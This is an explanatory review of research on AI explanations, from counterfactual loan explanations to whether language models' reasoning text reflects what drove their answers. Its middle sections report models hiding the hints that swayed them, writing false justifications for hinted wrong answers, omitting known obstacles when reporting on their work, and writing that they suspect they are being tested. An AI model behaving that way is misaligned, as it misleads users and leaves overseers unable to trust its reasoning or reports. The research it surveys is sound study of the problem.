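The kind of input mattered more than the kind of explanation. People predicted verdicts better when they had to consider the drinker's sex, or whether the stomach was full or empty, than when they had to consider weight or drinking time. In all three groups, only the predictions involving sex or stomach improved between the first half and the second. Warren and colleagues think this may be because those inputs had two values each, compared with 36 for weight and 60 for drinking time. If the same holds for loans, an applicant may learn more from "no missed payments instead of one" than from a precise income figure.

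*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) also found that people judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the system's decisions no better with them. Counterfactuals did improve people's own decisions about the same cases. This suggests that people had learned something about the subject, such as alcohol, which is different from learning how the program works.

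People can also draw false conclusions from these explanations about what causes what in the real world. The lender's model might give points for income only because income was correlated with repayment in its past data. Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments with 364 people in total and found that counterfactual explanations made them more likely to see the inputs an AI used as real-world causes. A warning that such systems pick up correlations, which need not be causal, reduced the effect. "If your income had been €2,800, we would have approved the loan" is true of the lender's model, but it doesn't show that another €300 a month would make the refused applicant more likely to repay.

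A single value may also be too little to learn from, which would explain why only counterfactuals with intervals significantly helped people in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. To give an interval, the first lender would tell the applicant that any debt up to €3,500 would have been acceptable if nothing else had changed. She might have guessed this from the single value if the lender used a plain sum, but not if it used a neural network, because the decision might then flip back to a refusal at some lower debt.

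### Visible weights and missed errors

A lender could publish its weights instead of describing changes, and let people do the calculation themselves. The Court of Justice doubted that people would understand a complex formula, but the table of points above is simple. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how much visible weights help, using a model that predicted the prices of New York apartments. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total.

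In the first experiment, four groups of about 250 people had a model's help in estimating apartment prices, and a fifth group had none. Two of the four groups saw the model's weights and two didn't. In each pair, one group's model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other's used eight features. The models gave the same rounded price for every apartment shown, so only the presentation differed. For each of twelve apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

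People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely than others did on ordinary apartments. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high because it added a fixed amount for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights had enough information to notice the problem, yet they corrected these predictions less than people who couldn't.

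The same display helped people predict the system but made them worse at noticing its errors, probably because the weights took up their attention. Both tasks are part of inspecting a system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got almost the same results in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. In a third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's errors better than those who saw them in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already considered the apartment carefully.

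In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The note drew attention to a fact already on the screen and contained no information about the model.

When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reanalysed the first two experiments, they found that the people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. These people's own estimates were also the least accurate and the furthest from the model's. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. It gives some support to the Court's ruling that a formula alone is not an explanation, although many lenders use more than eight features and nobody in the experiments was trying to contest a refusal.

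## Whether a language model's reasoning text states what drove its answer

The lender in the earlier example could publish its whole formula as four numbers, but a large language model has billions of weights, so nobody can check its answers that way. Many models do write out steps in ordinary words before they answer, and people often read this reasoning text, or chain of thought, as an account of how the model decided. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text and estimated that 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in papers on medicine (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

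### How the text can change the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the network turns everything written so far into numbers, passes them through dozens of layers, and gives every possible token a probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train a reasoning model to write at length before answering, largely by rewarding it when the final answer is right. That reward doesn't depend on whether the text describes how the model reached that answer.

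Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so its reasoning text can affect the answer. Suppose a model must find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It first writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13. When it reaches the final sum, the 13 is already in its input, and it only has to add three numbers. Without the written step, it would have to work out both the third side and the sum inside the network. This is one reason models often do better when they write out their steps.

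But the text doesn't record the whole computation. The answer also depends directly on the question, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the steps. The reader never sees the numbers the model computes to produce each token, and Barez and colleagues point out that much of this computation happens in parallel, while a sentence can describe only one line of reasoning. Unlike MYCIN's trace, which listed rules the program had run, a model's description of its own reasoning is more output from the same network.

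Reasoning text can sometimes help a model even when the words hardly matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they had a row of meaningless dots to work through, because the extra tokens gave the network more computation. The same review describes texts that contain an error the model doesn't go on to use. For example, a model may write that the third side of a triangle is 16, then add up the sides using the correct length, 13. The final answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would get a different one.

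### Adding a hint and looking for it in the text

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) introduced what became known as the hint test. Models were given worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave reasons for the wrong options without mentioning the position.

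Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method. In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, applied it to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, say C. The hint could be a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
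3. Keep the question only if the model's answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint, and calculate how often this happens across all the questions kept.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, readers saw an argument for C and could not tell that the model would have answered B without the hint.

The third step makes this good evidence because it shows that the hint made a difference without anyone having to look inside the network. It may include a few cases where the answer changed to match the hint by accident, since almost any change to a question can alter the answer when two options were almost equally likely. This is more likely with yes-or-no questions, where every changed answer matches the hint.

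The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) describes another experiment from the same study, in which the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. This is worse than only failing to mention the hints, because it gives the reader false reasons to accept a wrong answer.

The percentages also depend on the hints and on how the developers trained the model. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which its developers had not trained to reason at length. R1 mentioned them only 39% of the time in another study. In a test with more than 9,000 cases, Mehta (2025, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*) also found that models systematically underreported the hints.

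### Hints that change the steps without appearing in them

A hint can also affect the answer by changing the reasoning the model writes. In one example, the question was what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model wrote that the path must be complete and correctly answered "closed". When the question's metadata contained a hint pointing to "open", the model wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. This reasoning fails the hint test because it never mentions the metadata, but the step about an unobstructed path may well have helped produce the answer.

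Zaman and Srivastava give this example in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. They argue that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete texts as unfaithful, because any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They ran the test on five models with three hints: the professor's opinion, the metadata, and black squares that marked the right option in the examples and the suggested one in the question. They then applied other measures to the texts that failed.

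One test is to replace the whole reasoning text with three dots and ask the model for its answer again. If the answer changes, the text was affecting it. The table shows the results for the two largest models on 500 science questions.

| Model | Hint | Answers that changed to match the hint | Texts that failed the hint test | Failed texts that affected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | Professor | 84 | 55 | 31 of 55 |
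| Qwen-3-32B | Metadata | 156 | 147 | 36 of 146 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Black squares | 65 | 65 | 47 of 65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Professor | 174 | 120 | 15 of 120 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Metadata | 488 | 471 | 1 of 471 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Black squares | 6 | 6 | 3 of 6 |

With the professor hint, most of the Qwen texts that failed the hint test still affected the answer. With the metadata hint, the Llama model gave the same answer in 470 of 471 cases when dots replaced its written reasoning, so that reasoning had almost no effect on the answer.

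The fourth column needs to be read with care. Zaman and Srivastava had another language model judge the texts, and a text passed only if it clearly stated that the hint had influenced the answer. A text could therefore name the professor and still fail. They report that every Qwen text in the first row used at least some of the hint's vocabulary. The judge also missed texts that should have passed. Human raters found that about 16 of 100 texts acknowledged the hint, but the judge recognised only five of those. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis using only texts without any words from the hint, the overall pattern held.

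The next measure adjusts the model's weights to make it forget one written step at a time, then asks the question again without letting it write any reasoning first. If the answer changes, the step presumably matched something the model was using internally. With the professor hint, 32 of 34 texts from a small Llama model contained at least one such step, but only 25 of 191 from a small Gemma model did. The method works only when a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning text, so these counts cover only cases where the model could have answered without writing.

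A hint can affect the answer directly or through the text, and Zaman and Srivastava measured these two effects separately:

- Direct effect: add the hint, but keep the text that the model wrote without it.
- Indirect effect: leave out the hint, but insert the text that the model wrote with it.

Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 10% without the hint. If adding only the hint raises this to 35%, the direct effect is 25 percentage points. If inserting only the new text raises it from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

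With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the researchers used only texts that never named the hint. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. However, Zaman and Srivastava's example texts end by stating the answer. If the inserted texts did too, part of the indirect effect could come from the model copying the conclusion instead of following the argument.

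These measures show that a text affected the answer, but not that a reader could learn from it what the answer depended on. Someone who read the argument about the unobstructed path could spot its bad step. But they would expect the model to make the same mistake without the metadata, when in fact it answered correctly.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it answered the same question several times. They generated 128 texts per question and calculated the probability that at least one text in a random group would acknowledge the hint. For the professor hint and groups of 16, this probability reached almost 90% for the Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the two small Llama models. They interpret the increase with group size as evidence that single texts are incomplete.

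That 90% is possible even if few of the texts mention the hint. If 4 texts out of 40 mention it, a random group of 16 will include at least one of them 88% of the time, but a person who reads a single text has only a 10% chance of seeing the hint. For most models, the probability was barely higher in larger groups when the hint was metadata or black squares, and Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the rise with the professor hint was not just luck. But the difference could reflect how often the models mention each hint, because a hint that appears in one text out of ten would produce a steep rise and one that never appears would produce none.

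### Adding 36 and 59 by two routes

Researchers can also trace which parts of the network's internal computation contributed to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The network reached 95 by combining two parallel calculations. One approximated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, 5.

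When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. This is a good supporting explanation, because anyone who follows it will get 95, but it is false as a process explanation, because the model hadn't carried any digits. If the model got another sum wrong, a user who believed the description might look for a forgotten carry.

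Barez and colleagues include this example in their evidence against reasoning text, but the model gave the description after answering, in reply to a question, so it is a post-hoc explanation. If the model had written out the carried digits before it answered, they would have been part of its input and it could have used them. The example shows that a model's description of its own arithmetic can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often steps written before an answer misdescribe how the model reached it.

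### Finding the sentences that change the outcome

That computation was over in a moment, whereas a reasoning text can run to thousands of tokens. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore treated whole sentences as the units. They took ten difficult maths problems that a 14-billion-weight reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one successful and one unsuccessful text for each. The texts averaged 144 sentences. To measure how much a sentence mattered, they did the following:

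1. They kept the text up to and including the sentence, let the model finish it 100 times, and recorded the final answers.
2. They cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.
3. From this second set, they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of clearly different meaning, then compared the two sets of answers.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step changed the final answers more than calculations or recalled facts did. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, makes calculations look most important because a plan can't improve an answer that the model has to give before carrying out the plan.

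In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, using four binary digits for each of the five digits. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. The model's chance of ending up with 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when it started converting the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model then wrote that this disagreed with its earlier answer, rechecked its arithmetic, and explained in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

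Bogdan and colleagues also measured how later sentences changed when the network could no longer use an earlier one. Blocking sentence 12, which proposed checking the answer of 20, affected both the sentence that reported the disagreement and the one that explained it. This suggests that the self-correction was real and not just a way of writing. Across the 20 texts, though, the results of blocking and rerunning had an average correlation of only 0.20. Blocking also puts the network in a situation that never occurred in training. Bogdan and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

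Someone reading the text could not have known how much sentence 13 mattered. Finding out takes 100 new continuations per sentence, or more than 14,000 for a text of average length. The method also can't show the influence of something that no sentence mentions, such as a hint.

Deleting a step takes less work, but the result can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a model that justifies √144 = 12 by writing that 144 = 12 × 12. When researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12. The model didn't need the step but may still have used it, because networks often have several routes to the same answer and one can take over when another is missing. Changing one input at a time hid the causes of a loan refusal in the same way.

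### Is an incomplete text still evidence?

Barez and colleagues conclude that reasoning text alone is not enough to interpret a model, and that people should verify it before relying on it. They say a faithful text must contain correct reasoning, steps that the answer depends on, and all the relevant causes, but need not record every internal operation. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as separate from faithfulness, so a text can be faithful about the steps it reports even if it leaves out the hint.

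Much of the dispute is about that difference. Zaman and Srivastava are right that no paragraph could describe everything a network did. But the hint test counts only cases where the hint changed the answer, so reasoning text that omits the hint leaves out more than a minor detail. A letter from the lender would have the same fault if it discussed the applicant's income and debt but omitted the missed payment that led to her rejection.

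Requiring the reasoning to be correct is harder to defend. A text that accurately reported a mistake in the reasoning would then count as unfaithful, even though it is what someone looking for errors needs.

Barez and colleagues also set out the case for using reasoning text despite its gaps. A model might diagnose a patient by matching similar past cases, then justify the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The text would be unfaithful, but a doctor could still use it to check the diagnosis. They reply that the text could also hide a bias and make the doctor trust the model too much. They also describe a self-driving car that mistakes a cyclist for a road sign and writes that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would try to fix the wrong fault.

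Another defence is that on hard problems the model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps, so the text must contain at least part of the real reasoning. The conversion to decimal in the binary problem fits this view. Barez and colleagues accept that this may be true of some tasks, though they say direct evidence is limited. The argument is weaker when the prompt includes a hint, because the hint gives the model an answer however hard the problem is.

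The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning texts are faithful, and both papers recommend testing what happens when somebody changes the text or the network. They disagree mainly about what to assume before testing, and the evidence favours caution. In Zaman and Srivastava's own results, the text affected the answer in 47 of 65 cases in one setting and 1 of 471 in another, and a reader would have had no obvious way to tell whether a given text had affected the answer. Exame also reports mixed results from 2026 on whether reasoning text helps one model check another's actions.

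### What developers report about newer models

It's hard to say whether the rates of 25% and 39% have improved, because developers' reports on their 2026 models mostly measure other things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a long chapter on monitorability, or how well an observer can detect particular kinds of behaviour in a model. An observer could detect that a model had broken a rule even if the model's text gave a false reason.

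Two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to OpenAI's report, as quoted in thezvi's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is a step backwards in honest reporting, but it concerns how the models described their work, which may differ from what they wrote while reasoning.

OpenAI has also counted how often its models write that they suspect they are being tested. According to Exame, the company's November 2026 study covered six models. In one test, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%.

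The counts don't establish that such a sentence gives the reason for what the model did next. OpenAI's study counts mentions of the suspicion of being tested without checking whether that suspicion changed anything, whereas the hint test starts with something that changed the answer and checks whether the text mentions it. Researchers could check the suspicion's effect by removing the signs that a task is a test, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the model behaves differently.

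## Whether people understand the reasoning text they read

Researchers can find out how a sentence in a reasoning text affected the model's answer by deleting it and running the model again. Most people who use a model can only read the text, and even a faithful text is little use to them if they misread it. Since 2025, several experiments have asked readers to identify which sentences mattered, rate how clear a text was, or find the mistakes in it.

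### Guessing which sentence led to the next

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on. They used texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote about 15 school maths problems, all of which both models solved. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. Its text began roughly as follows, with letters marking the four sentences that participants could choose from:

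1. (A) Okay, James is doing sprints.
2. (B) He runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each one is 60 m.
3. The aim is to find the total for a week.
4. (C) Hmm, I'll take this one step at a time.
5. (D) First, what are the parts of the problem?
6. He does 3 sprints per session, 3 times a week.

The next sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose the sentence whose removal would make the model write something else at that point. As a hint, they saw the start of the replacement, "So first, maybe I should find ..." The correct answer was C, although B seems the obvious choice because it mentions the 60 meters.

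Levy and colleagues worked out the correct answers like this:

1. They deleted one earlier sentence and kept the problem and all the other sentences before the target.
2. They had the model write the next sentence again, always choosing the most probable token so that the result couldn't vary by chance.
3. Another language model scored how similar the new sentence was in meaning to the original, on a scale up to 10. A score of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or more meant that it hadn't. They ignored scores in between.
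4. They repeated this for the other earlier sentences, then made a question from one sentence that had influenced the target and three that had not.

They left out the sentence just before the target, because a model tends to write its last sentence again if that sentence is removed. They also checked 200 of the similarity judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

Eighty people with university degrees answered the same 50 questions, with a bonus for high scores. On average they got 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. They spent a little under a minute on each question, and taking longer didn't help. People with a technical education or previous experience of reasoning text did no better than the others. How well participants expected to do was not significantly related to their scores.

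Agreement between readers was not a reliable guide either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions, since 10 correct answers make 40% and 11 make 44%.)

Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Something in the Qwen3 texts seems to have drawn readers towards the wrong sentences. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

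### Does deleting a sentence show what the model relied on?

In the sprint example, deleting C changed what the model wrote next, although C wasn't the source of the 60-metre figure. That figure was also in the problem itself, which is presumably why deleting B made no difference. A participant who chose B correctly identified where the reasoning text first mentioned the 60 metres, but failed to predict what the model would do without that sentence.

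The instructions did ask for that prediction, so the low scores reflect a real failure. The method also counts a new sentence as unchanged if it means the same as the old one, so it measures more than wording. But a model can make the same point now or three sentences later and still reach the same answer. Levy and colleagues regenerated only the next sentence, so their test doesn't show whether deleting C would have affected the answer. Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish its text 100 times, so they could measure the effect on the answer.

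Always choosing the most probable token can also exaggerate or hide a sentence's influence. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of continuing with one sentence and a 49% chance of continuing with another. Deleting an almost irrelevant remark could reverse their order, and the method would count the remark as an influence. If deleting a different sentence cut the probability of the original continuation from 99% to 60%, the model would still choose that continuation, and the method would find no influence. Rerunning the model many times with randomly sampled tokens would have distinguished these two cases.

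A careful reader could work out the answers to some of the questions. One text says that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, then that Seattle has 20 sheep, then repeats that Charleston has four times as many. The next sentence multiplies 4 by 20. This step depended on the sentence about Seattle's 20 sheep. Most participants thought it depended on the first mention of "four times", but deleting that mention changed nothing because the text had just repeated the fact.

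In another text, the model works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" The correct answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see," because without it the model stated its conclusion instead of questioning it. Someone reading the text normally would have no reason to connect those two sentences. The opening may have made the model more likely to check its work, or the two continuations may have been almost equally likely anyway.

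Levy and colleagues argue that readers who get these connections wrong can't use the text as a faithful explanation. This objection is strong for someone who wants to know how the model works, or how it would continue if part of the text were missing. It matters less to someone checking James's total, who needs to know which numbers went into the sum but not why the model mentioned them in that order. The 29% figure therefore doesn't show that people were equally bad at telling which facts an answer depended on.

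### The text that trained models best was the hardest to read

Other researchers asked readers how clear they found the text. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, used questions about events that overlap in time. In one, a passage lists Morus Hasratyan's employers, and the question is where else he worked while at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

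Four groups of 25 people each rated five questions and answers, accompanied by one of these texts:

- the raw reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1
- a summary of that text by another model, GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's text and answer
- a verified trace, which a program assembled by naming the type of overlap ("during") and copying the relevant fact from the passage

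| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Raw text | Summary | Later explanation | Verified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| The task was frustrating | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but a median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.46, so they are probably means. The differences between the raw text and the verified trace were significant on every measure. Length may explain a lot of the differences, since the verified trace in the example is only two sentences long and R1 tends to write at length even about simple problems.

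Participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The verified trace got the highest score, 4.86 out of 5, although a program had built it from the data without any record of a model's reasoning. The questions labelled "faithfulness" asked only whether the text had gaps and agreed with the passage. These ratings measure plausibility, and no participant had to predict an answer or find a mistake. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues similarly found that people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately.

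Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text, always paired with the correct answers. R1's raw text produced the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. The verified traces, which people had found the clearest, were among the worst training material, about as bad as traces the researchers had deliberately made false.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) gives an example from a small Llama model they trained on false traces. Asked about Hasratyan, the model wrote that the relevant fact was his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then gave the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia. A reader could easily follow that trace but would not learn from it where the answer came from.

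These results concern small models that learned from another model's text, and they don't show which parts of its own text R1 needs. But they suggest that developers who train a model for accuracy shouldn't expect its reasoning to be readable too. Bhambri and colleagues recommend writing separate explanations for users. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show people what seem to be summaries instead of the raw text, which is a similar approach. A summary is easier to read, but it can omit or misstate parts of the original.

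### A clearer layout did not always help people find mistakes

Another approach is to have the model write in a form that people can check. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) designed a format in which the model gives the goal, assumptions and conclusion of each step. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. A user who finds a mistake can write a correction beside it, and the model redoes the solution from that point.

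Schröppel compared this with ordinary reasoning text in an experiment on school maths problems. Schröppel excluded people who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the screen, which left 80 of the 122 participants. Each participant judged four answers by the model Llama 3.3-70B, two of which were wrong, and tried to correct any that seemed wrong.

| | Structured steps (37 people) | Ordinary text (43 people) |
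|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Share of answers judged correctly | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Share of wrong answers successfully corrected | 0.36 | 0.60 |

People rated the structured steps significantly easier to use and more useful than ordinary text, but both of their performance scores were lower with the steps, though not significantly. Schröppel tested only whether the structured steps got higher ratings, but used a stricter test for performance, which looked for a difference in either direction. Under the stricter test, the difference in usefulness ratings would probably not have been significant.

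Only 13 people in the structured group and 24 in the other have correction scores, because the rest never recognised a mistake. About two thirds of the people who saw structured steps therefore missed both wrong answers, compared with fewer than half of those who saw ordinary text. In groups this small, chance could explain the gap, but the gap is no evidence that the new format helped.

The structured solutions were about three times as long, averaging 1,089 tokens compared with 345, because each step had to repeat whatever a reader would need to check it separately. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of a clearer structure. No group saw only the answers, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of text helped. Someone who accepted every answer without reading would have scored 0.50.

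Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, did find that layout helped. Their 125 participants each checked ten solutions to school maths problems, decided whether each was correct and, if not, picked out the faulty step. Participants who saw plain reasoning text detected 73.5% of the errors. Three interactive formats did better:

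- Highlighted text that appeared one step at a time: 80.6%
- Lines resembling computer code: 82.5%
- A diagram with boxes for the quantities and arrows for the operations: 85.6%

People were also slightly faster with the diagram, taking 58 seconds per solution compared with 65 for plain text.

The results may differ partly because Zhou and colleagues kept the same underlying solution in every format, whereas Schröppel's format made the model write more. The interactive versions also displayed a colour-coded list of the numbers in the problem, so a reader could quickly see if a solution used 12 instead of the problem's 15. That list could have helped even without the steps or the diagram.

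The proportion of wrong solutions probably mattered too. Zhou and colleagues drew their solutions from a set of 450 with a deliberate error and 50 correct ones. If participants saw the same mix, nine of their ten solutions were wrong, and they would soon have learned to be suspicious. People who use a model that is usually right have less reason to look for mistakes. Most adults can also solve school maths problems themselves, so both experiments mainly tested how well people check arithmetic.

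### Do people accept more wrong answers when they see reasoning?

Testing whether the text itself makes people more trusting requires a comparison group that doesn't see it. The first study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) wasn't designed to test this, but its participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's wrong answers in nine instances and disagreeing in four. ChatGPT explained its answers by default, and participants considered the explanations important for deciding whether to believe the answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* summarises the overall finding of that research: people relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when there was an explanation. Those explanations were for general-knowledge answers, though, and were not the long texts that reasoning models write before they answer.

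*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested reasoning text directly. Five groups of 25 people judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

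| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, people who saw the reasoning text accepted more of the correct answers but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that reasoning text made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", fell from 47.3% without any explanation to 41.9% with the reasoning text.

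The reasoning text seems to have helped most on problems that participants said they could not solve. On these, they judged 46.7% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with the reasoning text. A reader who can't find a solution may still notice a flaw in the argument, or at least that the model keeps changing its answer.

The paper recommends showing arguments on both sides, which produced the lowest share of accepted wrong answers. But each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, so gaps of less than 14 points could easily be due to chance. That threshold should probably be higher, because each person made several of the judgements. The seven-point reduction in accepted wrong answers is therefore weak evidence for two-sided arguments, and the experiment can't rule out that reasoning text makes people accept somewhat more wrong answers.

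Participants' sense of whether they understood the reasoning was a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. When they said that R1's text had helped them understand how it reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They may have disliked the texts that led to wrong answers, in which case their confusion was a useful warning. An interface that rewrote confused text to read smoothly could remove that warning.

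Participants also gave the most credit to the wrong kind of explanation, a one-sided argument by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which was asked to defend an answer it hadn't produced. They said 83.0% of the time that this argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the text R1 had written before answering.

### Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones

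Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied which mistakes readers notice in a model's reasoning. Each text reasoned about whether behaviour shown in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. The researchers took texts they had checked for errors and removed an important step, added a contradiction, or inserted a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Each of 800 participants read one text and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system to make similar judgements.

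| Text | Readers who reported an error | Agreement, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most readers noticed contradictions and invented details, and their trust fell. Fewer than four in ten reported an error when a step was missing, and some of them may have been guessing, since 15.5% reported an error in texts that had none. The study asked participants directly about errors, so people would probably notice fewer in ordinary use.

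Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Park and colleagues take this to mean that people judge the reasoning by whether they like its conclusion. That may be true, but people who are asked whether a system would make good moral judgements could reasonably consider whether its last one seemed right. The researchers also point out that people who reported an error tended to agree with the verdict less and trust the system less. On its own, this pattern is desirable, since people who notice a mistake should trust the system less.

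The effect of tone is more worrying. Readers saw the same reasoning in a neutral version, a hesitant one with words such as "perhaps", or a confident one with words such as "definitely". Compared with the neutral version, confident wording cut the odds that a reader would report an error by nearly 40%. Agreement and trust stayed about the same, so a study that measured only trust would have missed this effect.

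Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in unaltered texts from six models. Their participants could see what a text had left out by comparing it with the picture and the description, but a reader who hasn't seen the hint in a model's prompt has nothing to compare the model's argument with.

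## Experiments that tested several kinds of explanation on one task

A fair comparison of explanations keeps the task the same and changes only the explanation. People who saw a diagram of a language model's steps detected 85.6% of the errors in its maths, while people who saw ProtoPNet's matching pictures rejected fewer than half of its wrong predictions about birds. We can't conclude from these results that a diagram is a better explanation than a similar example, because most adults can check school maths but few can tell 200 species of bird apart.

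### Predicting a model's answer before and after explanations

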